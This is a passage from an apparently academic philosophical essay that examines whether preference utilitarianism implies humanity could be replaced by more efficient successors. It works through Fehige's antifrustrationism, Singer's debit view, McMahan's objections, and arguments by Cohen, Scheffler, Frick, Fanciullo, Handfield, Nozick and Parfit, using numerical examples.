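The philosopher Christoph Fehige turned the idea behind the ledger into a general principle for ranking worlds. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He concludes that, other things being equal, having a preference and satisfying it is just as good as not having the preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism.

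"We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," writes Christoph Fehige, in a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*. On this view, we ought to satisfy the preferences of whoever exists, but we need not create new beings whose preferences will be satisfied. The Center, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, lists eight works that criticise this view, so philosophers are far from agreed on it.

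Antifrustrationism ranks whole worlds, so it bears on whether replacement would be a loss on balance. It implies that a planet full of perfectly satisfied successors would be exactly as good as an empty one. If it is right, people who would be appalled by an empty Earth but are untroubled by replacement because the successors would be so well off would have to give up one of those reactions.

### The calculation on the debit view

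In the earlier example, 100 humans or 1,000 successors could live on the same resources each century, and killing the humans thwarted preferences worth 10,000 points. On this view, the 50 points of satisfaction in each life add no value, and only unsatisfied preferences count. If each human life leaves 5 points unsatisfied, keeping humanity leaves 500 points unsatisfied each century. The table compares this with two kinds of successor and with an empty world.

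| | Humans continue | Successors leaving 1 point each | Successors leaving 0.1 point each | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the killing, once | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Cost per century | −500 | −1,000 | −100 | 0 |
| Total after 10 centuries | −5,000 | −20,000 | −11,000 | −10,000 |
| Total after 20 centuries | −10,000 | −30,000 | −12,000 | −10,000 |
| Total after 25 centuries | −12,500 | −35,000 | −12,500 | −10,000 |
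| Total after 50 centuries | −25,000 | −60,000 | −15,000 | −10,000 |

Successors who each leave 1 point unsatisfied have a fifth of a human's frustration. But there are ten times as many of them, so their total frustration is twice humanity's, and replacing humanity with them is always worse, by a margin that grows every century. On the credit view, the same replacement would be a great improvement.

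If each successor leaves only 0.1 point unsatisfied, replacement breaks even after 25 centuries and is better from then on. More generally, if each successor leaves *u* points unsatisfied and *u* is less than 0.5, replacement breaks even after 10,000 / (500 − 1,000*u*) centuries, which is 100 centuries when *u* is 0.4. If *u* is 0.5 or more, replacement never breaks even.

So the debit view can still permit replacement, but it sets a much higher standard for the successors. It also turns their main advantage on the credit view, that the same resources can support more lives, into a disadvantage, because every extra life brings some extra frustration. With only 100 of the more contented successors instead of 1,000, replacement would break even after a little over 20 centuries instead of 25.

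It is therefore best to have no successors at all. An empty world breaks even after exactly 20 centuries, sooner than any world with successors whose preferences are ever frustrated. So anyone who adopts the debit view to resist replacement also has an argument for extinction without replacement.

That argument becomes stronger if nobody has to be killed. Suppose that people stop having children, as Shiller proposes, and that this thwarts wishes worth only 1,000 points. Two centuries after the last human has died, the empty world already has the better score. The debit view counts heavily against a massacre but much less against a peaceful decline.

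### Counting only those who exist anyway

The prior-existence view also blocks the inference, but it can allow that satisfied preferences have positive value, as long as they belong to beings who will exist anyway. In the example, the 100 humans now alive would gain 5,000 points by living out their lives, and killing them would thwart preferences worth 10,000. Replacement is therefore worse by 15,000 points. Later centuries don't change this figure, because everyone alive then, human or successor, would exist only as a result of the choice. The view also doesn't support emptying the world to prevent future people's frustrations, since those don't count either.

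McMahan argues that Singer was wrong to see the protection of persons as an advantage of counting preferences rather than pleasure, because a hedonistic utilitarian can adopt the prior-existence view too. The protection depends on whether the theory is about making particular individuals better off or about producing as much of something as possible. A hedonist who counts only existing people's pleasure can reject replacement, while a preference utilitarian who counts everyone's satisfaction on the total view may have to accept it.

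Persson reports that Singer once proposed applying the total view to beings who are not self-conscious and the prior-existence view to those who are. This would have made persons irreplaceable and some animals replaceable. Singer dropped the proposal in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* because he thought preference utilitarianism distinguished sharply enough between these beings without it.

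He thinks the prior-existence view is inadequate mainly because of another of Parfit's cases. A pregnant woman learns that her child will have a disability that makes life worse but still worth living, and that a harmless pill would prevent it. A second woman, who has not yet conceived, learns that any child she conceives now will have the same disability, but that if she waits three months her child will not. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Parfit and Singer think that they do something equally wrong. The first woman's child can complain of having missed a better life, but the second woman's child cannot, because waiting would have produced a different child. The prior-existence view therefore implies that the second woman did nothing wrong. It also doesn't explain what is wrong with the wasteful climate policy that Shiller discusses.

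On the debit view, all three choices are wrong, because each leads to people with more unsatisfied preferences than the people who would otherwise have existed. McMahan adds an even more serious objection to the prior-existence view. If beings who exist only because of our choice don't count, we have no reason for their sake to avoid creating someone whose every desire will go unfulfilled, and few people could accept that conclusion.

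But the case of the two women supports replacement less than Singer thought. McMahan points out that it compares outcomes with the same number of people, whereas replacement adds a new person to make up for the loss of an existing one. He asks us to compare saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 with creating somebody who will live to 60. Each choice provides 60 years of good life, yet it is hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the existing one. So we can agree that the woman should have waited without agreeing that new lives make up for lost ones.

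The debit view and the prior-existence view are strongest as objections to replacing humanity with beings that do not exist yet. If a thousand aliens already exist, their preferences count just as ours do. Suppose each would gain 50 points from having the Earth's resources. On the prior-existence view, their total gain of 50,000 points outweighs the 15,000 that humans would lose. The debit view may imply the same, since on that view we should avoid leaving existing preferences unsatisfied. Cowen's aliens, who already have preferences when they arrive, are therefore a harder case for a preference utilitarian than machines that nobody has built yet.

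Machines can also be a hard case for the prior-existence view. Before anyone builds them, only the people they would harm count, so building machines that will kill everyone is wrong. Once the machines exist, their preferences count too, and if there are enough of them, humanity may be obliged to give way. The view is therefore not a very secure defence against replacement.

### The better-satisfied clone

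In 2011 Mark Bernstein, one of several philosophers who commented on Singer's extract, raised the problem of replacement with him. Bernstein imagined a near-clone of himself who could come into existence only after Bernstein's death and would have more of his preferences satisfied than Bernstein would have had. He asked what principled reason a preference utilitarian who holds the total view could give for not making the exchange. If there is none, he doubted that preference utilitarianism is much better off than hedonism.

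Singer replied that he didn't see why it mattered that the replacement was a clone. He appealed to the debit view, on which creating the new person's preferences opens debits and satisfying them only closes those debits, leaving nothing to compensate for thwarting Bernstein's preferences. In the same reply, he acknowledged that the debit view has problems.

Another commentator, Leslie Francis, had already argued that the debit view was incomplete. For a utilitarian, a large enough credit must be able to outweigh a debit. Unless thwarted preferences have a kind of absolute weight, which Francis thought implausible, the satisfactions of other beings could still justify killing someone.

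Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He said in the National Humanities Center discussion that he had made a more limited point, that creating a being whose life is just as good does not balance the harm of killing someone. He thought this was enough to defeat the usual argument for eating animals that have an interest in their future. But it did not show that killing a being could never be justified by replacing it with one whose life would be much better.

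Singer concedes that his argument doesn't rule out replacement by beings with much better lives. This matters a great deal because supporters of replacement usually imagine successors who are far better off than we are, or far more numerous.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with the debit view, on which a satisfied life produces no credits, however good it is. A much better life would only have more debits that somebody cancels. If such a life can outweigh a killing, it must have some value apart from the satisfaction of the new being's preferences. Singer had already introduced such a value into his theory to deal with another problem.

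### Universes with and without people

Singer raises that problem himself. Everyone has some unfulfilled desires, so on the debit view, creating even a child who will be very happy and satisfy nearly all her preferences makes things slightly worse. The view therefore implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born.

Singer compares two imaginary universes. The Nonsentient Universe never contains sentient life. In the Peopled Universe, several billion people lead rich lives, with love, friendship and meaningful work. They care for the forests and the animals, and write literature and music as good as Shakespeare's and Mozart's. They prevent or relieve much suffering, but they are mortal and can't satisfy all their desires. On a pure debit view, the Nonsentient Universe is better because it contains no unsatisfied preferences.

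Singer finds it obvious that the Peopled Universe is better than the empty one. He admits that a preference utilitarian could insist that the two are equally good, and could attribute our reluctance to agree to an evolved instinct to have children and care for them. But the debit view actually ranks the empty universe higher, because some desires in the Peopled Universe go unsatisfied.

Singer rejects one way of avoiding this conclusion, which appeals to people's gladness at being alive. R. M. Hare had argued that because he enjoyed his life, he was glad his parents had not aborted the foetus he came from, and that other things being equal we should therefore not abort a foetus that would become someone who enjoys life. By similar reasoning, we should create the Peopled Universe because its inhabitants would be glad of it. For Singer, we can learn what would satisfy people who will exist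 by imagining ourselves in their place, but this gives us no reason to bring their preferences into existence, just as a thirsty person's need for water is no reason to make people thirsty.

Since preferences alone didn't support the conclusion he wanted, Singer added a second kind of value that does not depend on them. Sidgwick thought that only pleasure had this kind of value. Singer leaves open whether love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty also have it. The Peopled Universe is better than the empty one because it contains such goods. The same is true of a Happy Sheep Universe, in which the only sentient beings are contented sheep that die quickly and painlessly. A hedonist might have to rank the sheep universe above the peopled one if the sheep enjoyed a greater surplus of pleasure.

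The philosopher Jan Narveson objected that no value is independent of preferences. In his view, people who favour an empty universe merely have weirder preferences than those who favour a full one. If he is right, Singer cannot add a value that is independent of preferences, and the Peopled Universe is better only in the sense that most of us prefer it.

Singer was not persuaded. In his replies he said he was now more open to the idea that some things are good regardless of what anyone currently prefers. He had already admitted that adding this kind of value to preference utilitarianism gave up one of utilitarianism's attractions. His theory now had to explain how to weigh one kind of value against another, which a theory with only one kind does not have to do.

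This addition also reopens the question of replacement, since the answer depends on what has this second kind of value. Singer observes that someone might find the greatest intrinsic value in solitude amid vast wilderness, which would favour a world with very few inhabitants. Someone who finds it in happiness would have to ask how happy the successors would be. If it lies in literature and friendship, successors who neither write nor make friends might add none, even if all their preferences were satisfied.

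### McMahan's objections

In his 2025 paper in *Ethics & Bioethics*, McMahan argues that the debit view is untenable and that adding another kind of value cannot save Singer's position. He agrees with Singer that persons are not replaceable in practice, but he thinks preference utilitarianism can't explain why.

McMahan draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. A conditional desire matters only if the person is going to stay alive, and the desire for water is usually of this kind. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book or to see one's children grow up, gives the person a reason to stay alive. McMahan thinks the debit view fits conditional desires reasonably well, although he notes that even quenching a thirst can be intensely pleasant. But he thinks the view gets categorical desires wrong.

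McMahan argues that we begin life with no desires and develop categorical ones only as we mature. If developing and satisfying such a desire left us no better off than before we had it, satisfying desires could never make anyone's life positively good. A life in which every desire was satisfied would have a value of zero, and every real life would fall below that. So if satisfying preferences makes lives go well, developing and satisfying a new preference must be good for the person who has it. McMahan sees no reason for this to change when we create the person as well as the preference.

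A defender of the debit view might reply that we want new interests only because we already want to go on having a good life, so their value comes from satisfying an older desire. McMahan answers that this assumes what it is supposed to explain. On the debit view, a good life could consist only in satisfying the desires one already has, so there would be no reason to want new ones, which might be frustrated. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that being without some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness. If Russell was right, an unsatisfied desire is not simply a privation.

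These objections are strong, but a committed antifrustrationist can accept much of what McMahan says and deny that it is absurd. On that view, a life can be better or worse depending on how much frustration it contains, even if it never rises above zero. The antifrustrationist can't, however, say that a very good life is good for the person living it, in the sense of being better than nothing. That is a lot to give up, since preference utilitarianism was appealing partly because it seemed to explain what makes life good.

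McMahan then presents Singer with a dilemma about his second kind of value. In the example, each human life leaves 5 points of preferences unsatisfied, so having children is permissible only if the love, happiness and other goods in a new life can outweigh those 5 points. Suppose these goods are worth 6 points, so that a new life adds 1 point overall. Killing a person thwarts preferences worth 100 points, so a hundred new lives would make up for one killing. Persons would then be replaceable, though not one for one.

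Singer could avoid this by giving preferences lexical priority, so that no amount of other goods could outweigh a frustrated preference. Then no number of new lives would make up for a killing. But the goods in a child's life would also never outweigh the child's 5 points of frustration, so it would be wrong to have children. McMahan concludes that Singer must either accept that persons are replaceable or oppose having children.

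McMahan's own explanation of why persons are irreplaceable begins with interests. In his view, the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely their present mind is connected with their future mind. A newborn infant has almost no memories, plans or character to connect it with the adult it might become, so its interest in living on is weak, while an adult's is normally very strong. McMahan thinks the reason to protect an existing interest is stronger than the reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone new.

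He sees that this is not enough, because a very large number of new lives could still outweigh one person's interest. So he adds constraints against harming and killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to it. These constraints limit what we may do to people even for the sake of a better outcome. They are incompatible with utilitarianism, so he rejects every form of it. He doesn't think the constraints are absolute. Replacing a person might be permissible in principle under extreme conditions, but he believes such conditions will never arise in practice.

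McMahan is writing mainly about killing one person to create another, or a few others. Replacing humanity with a vast civilisation that lasts for millions of years is about as extreme a case as there could be, and he would need very strong constraints to forbid it. Constraints also govern only how we act, so someone who accepts them can say that nobody may kill humanity to make way for successors and still believe that the successors' world would contain more of what matters. Nor do these constraints forbid people to choose to have no children.

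### Whether any version is stable

A simpler solution for a preference utilitarian might be to satisfy people's existing preferences before creating new ones. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke considers what would justify this, and imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes them strongly want whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will be delighted that it is. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximize preference satisfaction, but most people would not want to be connected.

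Zinke thinks that a rule giving priority to existing preferences would explain this reluctance, but doubts that preference utilitarianism can justify the rule. The natural reasons for the rule concern a person's autonomy or identity, or being the author of one's own preferences. These reasons have no natural place in a theory on which only the amount of satisfaction matters.

The debit view gives a partial answer, since it implies that the preferences the machine creates are worth nothing. But it also needs an account of what happens when a preference disappears without being satisfied. Zinke describes a teenager with a terrible voice who longs to be a pop star, and whose parents gently interest her in painting instead. If losing the old wish cancels the debit, then painlessly killing someone would seem to cancel all their debits, and the view would lose its objection to killing. If it doesn't,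 the parents have achieved very little. A defender can plausibly reply that changing one's mind cancels a debit but dying does not, though this seems to rest on the thought that people are entitled to revise their own aims, which is again a concern with autonomy.

One version of the theory avoids most of these difficulties. Existing people's preferences count in full. A new life counts against an outcome if it would contain more frustration than satisfaction, and otherwise counts for nothing. This version implies that creating miserable beings is bad, but not that having happy children is bad or that an empty universe would be better. In the example, the successors' satisfactions count for nothing however many centuries pass, so killing humanity to make way for them is always worse.

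But this version can't explain why Parfit's second woman should wait three months, because either child would have a life worth living, and it gives such lives no weight. It has the same problem with the wasteful climate policy. It also can't explain well why a life's frustrations should count against creating it when its satisfactions can never count in favour. And it doesn't protect us against successors who already exist and want what we have.

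A preference utilitarian can, without contradiction, use the debit view, the prior-existence view or the version just described to reject the argument that satisfying enough new preferences makes up for killing everyone. But each view has implications that most people would find very hard to accept, and each needs an assumption beyond the instruction to satisfy preferences. On all three views, humanity's continuing beyond the people alive now has value only to the extent that those people want it to continue.

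## The case that humanity's survival is valuable in itself

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. As Mogensen points out, the key difference seems to be that if humanity continues, others will outlive them. But successors who replaced us would also outlive the last humans. Anyone who thinks something would still be lost, even if the successors fared better than we do, needs to say what it is.

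G. A. Cohen, Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have each given an answer that doesn't depend on adding up satisfied preferences. All three rely on some version of final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Utilitarians find final value only in satisfied preferences or pleasure, but Cohen, Scheffler and Frick also find it in things such as paintings, cultures and perhaps humanity itself.

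A thing's final value can depend on its history as well as its internal qualities. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of a dress that is valuable because it belonged to Princess Diana. An exact copy would not have that value. So even successors who matched us in every internal quality might lack some of the value that humanity has.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

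In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Suppose a museum destroys a fine statue so that a sculptor can use the material for a slightly better one. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world will be pleased. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen objects that such a person treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value".

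1. If an existing thing is valuable for its own sake, we have reason to regret its destruction, and not only any fall in the total amount of value.
2. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason for regret when something better takes the thing's place.
3. That person therefore fails to value the thing in the way it deserves.
4. So we have some reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when replacements would be better.

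The earlier sums treat people much as the museum treats its statue, since it makes no difference whose life supplies the 50 points.

Cohen applied this reasoning to human beings. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) report in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that he thought we have one reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain form of value, and another because "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, since they belong to the package we cherish. Pugh and colleagues think an advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require human nature to be superior to every alternative. If evolution had given us a very different nature, that nature would have been worth keeping instead.

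Cohen was discussing genetic enhancement, but his argument counts more clearly against replacement. Pugh and colleagues note that parents can love a child as it is and still try to improve it, whereas someone who leaves a spouse for a more charming partner replaces one person with another. Similarly, All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, could install electricity and remain the same college. Humanity might therefore change a great deal over time without losing anything Cohen wanted to keep. His principle counts directly against Shiller's preference for building good lives from scratch over improving our own.

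The principle applies less clearly if nobody is killed. Pugh and colleagues point out that particular human beings exist now, but future humans don't yet exist to be conserved. If the last generation has no children, it destroys no existing person. Cohen's argument covers this case only if humanity is itself an existing thing, in addition to its present members. It seems reasonable to say that it is, since a language can die out even if all its speakers live to old age.

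Nebel raises a problem for Cohen's principle once a replacement has happened. He imagines that All Souls College has turned itself into a Christian rock record label, and that we could still reverse the change. Cohen would surely want to reverse it, but his principle favours whatever valuable thing exists now, so it gives us some reason to keep the record label and none to bring back the college. Similarly, the principle gives us a reason not to let successors replace humanity, but once they had done so, it would give a reason to keep them and no reason to restore humanity.

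Nebel also doubts that valuing a thing for its own sake always involves wanting to keep it. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody minds exchanging it for a slightly more pleasant one. Nebel's version of conservatism covers only valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and is based on concern for their good. It would protect individual people, but it would protect humanity as a whole only if something could be bad for humanity without being bad for any human being, which is hard to believe.

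Another worry is that Cohen has turned a common error into a principle. Economists often regard a preference for the existing state of affairs as irrational and call it status quo bias. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that the bias is sometimes fully rational and that the value of existing things may justify it. Even so, most people find Cohen's principle more convincing when the replacement is only slightly better. In the earlier example, successors just over 2 per cent more efficient than humans would be enough to justify replacement over a hundred centuries, and Cohen's principle gives us a reason to reject that result. It gives us much less reason to reject successors who are ten times as efficient, because Cohen admits that a large enough gain can outweigh his bias.

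### Scheffler on valuing

Scheffler begins from people's attitudes to things, not from the things themselves. As Nebel explains Scheffler's view, to value something is partly to see oneself as having reasons to treat it in certain ways, such as cherishing and preserving it. If the thing is worth valuing, these reasons are genuine. We can recognise that many traditions are valuable without being attached to them, and we have no duty to care about them all. But we have reason to preserve the valuable things we do value, even when something equally good could replace them. We can't yet value the replacement in the same way, because valuing requires attachment and we can become attached only to things that exist.

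Much of what people value consists of human activities that span many generations, such as scientific research, religious worship and the use of a language. Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He expects that many of our projects, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, an essay on his book of that name, quotes his conclusion that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. He means that the prospect of humanity's imminent end would do more to undermine our ability to treat other things as mattering than the prospect of our own death does.

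Unlike the asteroid, replacement leaves successors who might carry on some of what we value. Handfield considers this possibility in a footnote to *A good exit*. He thinks future achievements can benefit us even if the people responsible don't belong to our biological species, provided their culture is continuous with ours. Our lives would be no better if unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe happened to produce the same achievements.

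On this view, it matters a great deal which successors replace us. Machines that had learned mathematics and music from us and went on developing them would preserve much of what Scheffler's argument gives us reason to protect, while conquerors who only kept our books in a vault would preserve very little. No successors could continue everything, because some activities, such as bringing up one's grandchildren or curing human diseases, need human beings.

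Fanciullo (2024) notes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that Scheffler also recognises reasons that don't depend on anyone's attachments. These are reasons to extend "the chain of human generations" in conditions that allow people to flourish. Taken literally, they would rule out non-human heirs, but the argument about our projects doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

In a related argument, according to Fanciullo, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think that letting humanity end would wrong people in the past who made grave sacrifices for future generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the generations exist and have lives worth living. Someone who died so that a people could be free presumably did not have machine successors in mind. It is hard to say whether successors who honoured that sacrifice, and lived freely because of it, would make it worthwhile.

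Scheffler gives us reasons to protect the things we value, and not only to spare ourselves the distress of losing them. A utilitarian might accept that attachments matter but explain this more simply, by the pain of losing what we are attached to. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) argues that we become attached to the things that make up our lives, and that the pain of severing these attachments gives us a reason to favour an object someone is attached to over one that nobody is. But if only this pain mattered, a sudden and painless extinction would involve no loss of this kind.

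### Frick on humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that doing so would maximise the number of happy lives. The second, which he defends, is that humanity has final value and sustaining it is the right response to that value. Efficient successors could produce more happy lives than we can, so any objection to replacing us with them has to rest on the second reason.

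Frick starts by comparing humanity to great works of art, wonders of nature and cultures, which many people think we should preserve for their own sake. He holds that humanity belongs with them because of its unique capacities. Finneron-Burns quotes his list, which includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, a sense of history, and the ability to produce and appreciate art and science. Frick then argues that people who respond properly to something valuable in this way will want it to last, but need not want more of it. For example, someone who cherishes a cathedral wants it to stay standing but isn't obliged to build others.

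The last step explains why, for Frick, a very large population living all at once is no substitute for a long human future. It also means that a thousand successors don't automatically outrank a hundred humans. Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than the Great Sphinx of Giza, because a forest lasts only if new trees replace those that die. Caring for humanity therefore does commit us to creating people, though it is unclear how many. Frick might even accept Shiller's suggestion of keeping a few small human communities, provided they flourished.

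Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, gives a different reason to doubt that the sum of happiness is what matters. A dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia because it has far more people. Yet failing to postpone extinction seems terrible if we lose a utopian future as a result, but much less so if we lose a dystopian one. This suggests that the character of the future matters too, though a world of our successors could also have an excellent character.

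Frick's list of capacities makes the same difficulty worse, because it doesn't include biology. If humanity is valuable because it can reason, respond to morality and make music, then successors who do these things seem valuable for the same reasons. Finneron-Burns draws this conclusion about any view that identifies humanity with what it can do. She notes that Frick himself imagines human generations that don't know earlier ones existed, and says that much of what we mean by humanity would then be lost even though the species survives. If so, machines that remembered Homer and the abolition of slavery might have a better claim to be our continuation than humans who had forgotten everything.

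Frick could reply by returning to the comparison with art. Fine brushwork helps explain why a painting is valuable, but another canvas with equally fine brushwork doesn't make up for destroying it. Likewise, our capacities might explain why humanity is valuable without making any other species with those capacities an acceptable substitute. On this reading, replacement destroys one thing of final value and creates another. That is a loss, but Frick would then need something like Cohen's principle to explain why we shouldn't make the exchange.

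### How much the loss would weigh

In the earlier example, replacing humanity produces 45,000 more points of satisfaction each century, after a one-off harm of 10,000. If the loss of humanity counts as a further one-off harm of one million points, replacement still comes out ahead after about 22 and a half centuries. If humanity instead adds value in every century that it exists, replacement eventually comes out ahead only if that value is less than 45,000 points a century.

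Cohen and Frick would probably object to expressing their views in points. But they both accept that a reason to preserve something can give way to other considerations, so it is fair to ask when. Fanciullo complains that people who think humanity has value beyond the welfare of future people say little about how much of this value there is. He argues that they can't give a satisfactory answer.

His argument compares human survival with a gradual extinction that cuts no lives short. If all future lives would be barely worth living, survival is better. If all of them would be slightly too bad to be worth living, extinction is presumably better. If we change the good lives into bad ones one at a time, at some point survival stops being better than extinction. Someone who counts only welfare can say this happens when total welfare is no longer positive.

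Someone who also counts humanity's value might say that survival stops being better as soon as total welfare becomes negative. But then humanity's value makes a difference only when total welfare is exactly zero, so it matters no more than a change to one life. If survival can still be better even when total welfare is negative, Fanciullo sees no principled point at which it would stop being better.

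Fanciullo considers the reply that survival and extinction might be only roughly comparable, as Bach's genius and Einstein's may be. Neither was clearly the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have settled the matter. Fanciullo answers that there must still be a point at which survival stops being roughly comparable with extinction and becomes worse, and that point seems just as arbitrary. He concedes that there might be a correct answer that we can't identify. He concludes that appeals to humanity's additional value are suspect, but doesn't claim to have shown that they are false.

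The charge of arbitrariness seems too strong, because it applies to anyone who thinks more than one thing matters. We can be sure that saving a life justifies breaking a promise to meet for lunch, even if we don't know exactly how serious a promise would have to be to outweigh a life. Even someone who counts only welfare has to weigh pains against joys to decide which lives are barely worth living.

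The other half of Fanciullo's dilemma is a weaker objection when the question is replacement. Fanciullo reports that Frick thinks our reason to preserve humanity would be "outweighed or cancelled" if future lives were not worth living. If the reason is cancelled, humanity might have great value whenever human lives are good and none when they are bad. This value would rarely affect a comparison with an empty world, since good lives are already better than nothing, but it could decide a comparison between good human lives and even better successor lives. Defenders of this view would still have to say roughly how much better the successors' lives must be for the gain to justify the loss.

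### When humanity ends

In *On becoming extinct*, James Lenman (2002) argues that, from an impersonal perspective, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. We will disappear eventually, since the universe won't stay habitable forever. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman points out that a species, unlike an individual, can't die tragically young, because it has no proper lifespan. Whether we are living in humanity's childhood or its old age depends on how much longer it lasts.

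Handfield illustrates this by comparing a human population the size of New York's, which lasts a short time, with one the size of Swindon's, which lasts much longer. The total number of people who ever live is the same in both, and their lives are equally good. He sees no reason to prefer either, contrary to Frick, who prefers a long human future.

Cohen, at least, doesn't need to claim that lasting longer is good in itself. A fire that destroys a painting today destroys something valuable, even if the painting would have crumbled to dust in a thousand years. Handfield accepts this distinction, but he doubts that preserving cultural objects matters much once people are gone. He imagines a meteorite that wipes out humanity, and thinks it would not be worth one person suffering a kick in the shins for the contents of the Uffizi Gallery to outlast us for a while. This seems right about paintings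 that nobody will see again, but we can infer little from it about humanity, which includes the people who appreciate them.

Lenman thinks concern about extinction is reasonable because people want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children. This concern is personal, and non-human heirs might satisfy it.

Handfield develops the contrast between personal and impersonal reasons. In his model, a generation's well-being consists of private goods, which it enjoys for itself, and shared goods, which it receives when later generations continue its projects. The last generation loses most of these shared goods, so people near the end have a strong reason to keep the species going. But if the new generations would have wretched lives, it would be impartially better not to create them. Handfield thinks this conflict will almost certainly arise if humanity lasts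 long enough, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable and any other refuge will eventually fail. He believes that by then the impartial reasons to stop will outweigh even a conservative attachment such as Cohen's.

Handfield is discussing bad human lives, and doesn't argue that good lives should be replaced by better ones. But on the total view, efficient successors would produce a similar conflict much earlier, because in the example each human life uses resources that could support ten of theirs. He also describes the reverse case, where later generations would live well but destroy the institutions we cherish. We might then have a personal reason to prefer that they never exist, although it would be impartially better if they did. He thinks this is unlikely among our own descendants, since people so hostile to our culture would hardly count as its heirs, but the case fits replacement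 by strangers well.

If Handfield is right, much of the loss would be a loss to us and to those who share our projects. That brings the position closer to Bernard Williams's defence of loyalty to humans. Cohen and Frick make the stronger claim that humanity has value that even someone with no stake in its survival should recognise. This disagreement is hard to settle by argument because everyone judging humanity's value is attached to it.

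### What this means for preference utilitarianism

The disagreement with preference utilitarianism is clearest when nobody minds extinction. Suppose people gradually lose interest in whether humanity continues, have no children, and die contentedly among their artificial companions. A preference utilitarian then has no unsatisfied wish for humanity's survival to weigh against the successors' gains. Frick would still say that something of final value has been lost, and Cohen would agree if humanity counts as an existing thing. Scheffler's reasons based on attachment would disappear with the attachments, but his other reasons to extend the chain of generations would remain.

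Someone who adds the claim that humanity is valuable in itself is rejecting preference utilitarianism's theory of value rather than reinterpreting it. Singer departed from the theory in a similar way when he appealed to a value independent of preferences.

Someone can reject preference utilitarianism and still accept that replacement would be better on balance. If humanity's final value counts towards how good an outcome is, and is large enough, the successors' world is worse even though it contains more satisfaction. But Cohen defends keeping what we have even when the alternative would contain more value, so he could agree that the successors' world would be better and still think that we should keep humanity.

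## The case that the implication refutes utilitarianism

Some critics accept the inference and use it against the theory. They argue that if utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone to make room for more efficient beings, then utilitarianism is false. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three books on the moral standing of animals and machines. The books' general principles seem to them to invite a radical demotion of human interests. They say a reader can either welcome this demotion or find it absurd enough to reject any principle that requires it.

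Rejecting the principle is valid reasoning, but it shows only that at least one premise is false. A preference utilitarian can reject the credit view, for example, and keep the theory, so the objection is strongest against people who hold both the total view and the credit view.

### Nozick's utility monster

In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines "utility monsters" who gain enormously more utility from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that we all be sacrificed "in the monster's maw", because that would produce the greatest total utility.

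Utilitarians usually have a good reason to share things fairly evenly. A tenth loaf of bread does less for someone than a first, so moving a loaf from a person with ten to a person with none raises the total. The monster is different because its gains never shrink. In the earlier example, humans get 5 points of satisfaction from each unit of resources. Suppose the monster gets 50, however many units it already has. Moving a unit from a human to the monster then always adds 45 points. If the monster takes all 1,000 units and the humans starve, it gets 50,000 points in the first century. Subtracting 10,000 for the humans' thwarted preferences leaves 40,000, compared with the 5,000 that humans would have produced.

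On this theory, the strength of the monster's claim depends on the rate at which it turns resources into satisfaction, not on how greedy it is. A modest monster that never asks for anything has a very strong claim if its rate is high enough, while a person who wants everything but gets little satisfaction from each extra unit has a weak one. In the preference version, the rate would fall if the monster strongly wanted other people to keep their food, because giving it the food would thwart that preference.

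Nozick's objection applies to the sacrifice of animals as well as humans. He introduced the utility monster while discussing how we treat animals, and he applied the same reasoning to cases where people are in the monster's position. If people always gain more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, a rule that permits every such sacrifice makes animals "too subordinate to persons".

### From one monster to many successors

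In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit argues that the utility monster is a poor test of utilitarianism. Giving it all of mankind's resources would produce the most happiness only if its life were millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He thinks we can't imagine such a life even dimly, so we can't use it to test a moral principle. But he adds that a vast population is another utility monster, whose greater total happiness comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of one.

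Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Efficient successors are easier to accept. In the example, 1,000 successors produce the same 50,000 points as the monster, and each has a life as good as a human's. They aren't hard to imagine, so Parfit's reply to Nozick doesn't help here. Nor can we complain about inequality among the survivors, since the successors all fare equally well. Nozick noticed something similar about killing one person and creating another who will be just as happy, which changes neither the total nor its distribution.

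Like Cowen's aliens, though, the single monster already exists, so it counts under the prior-existence view, unlike successors nobody has created.

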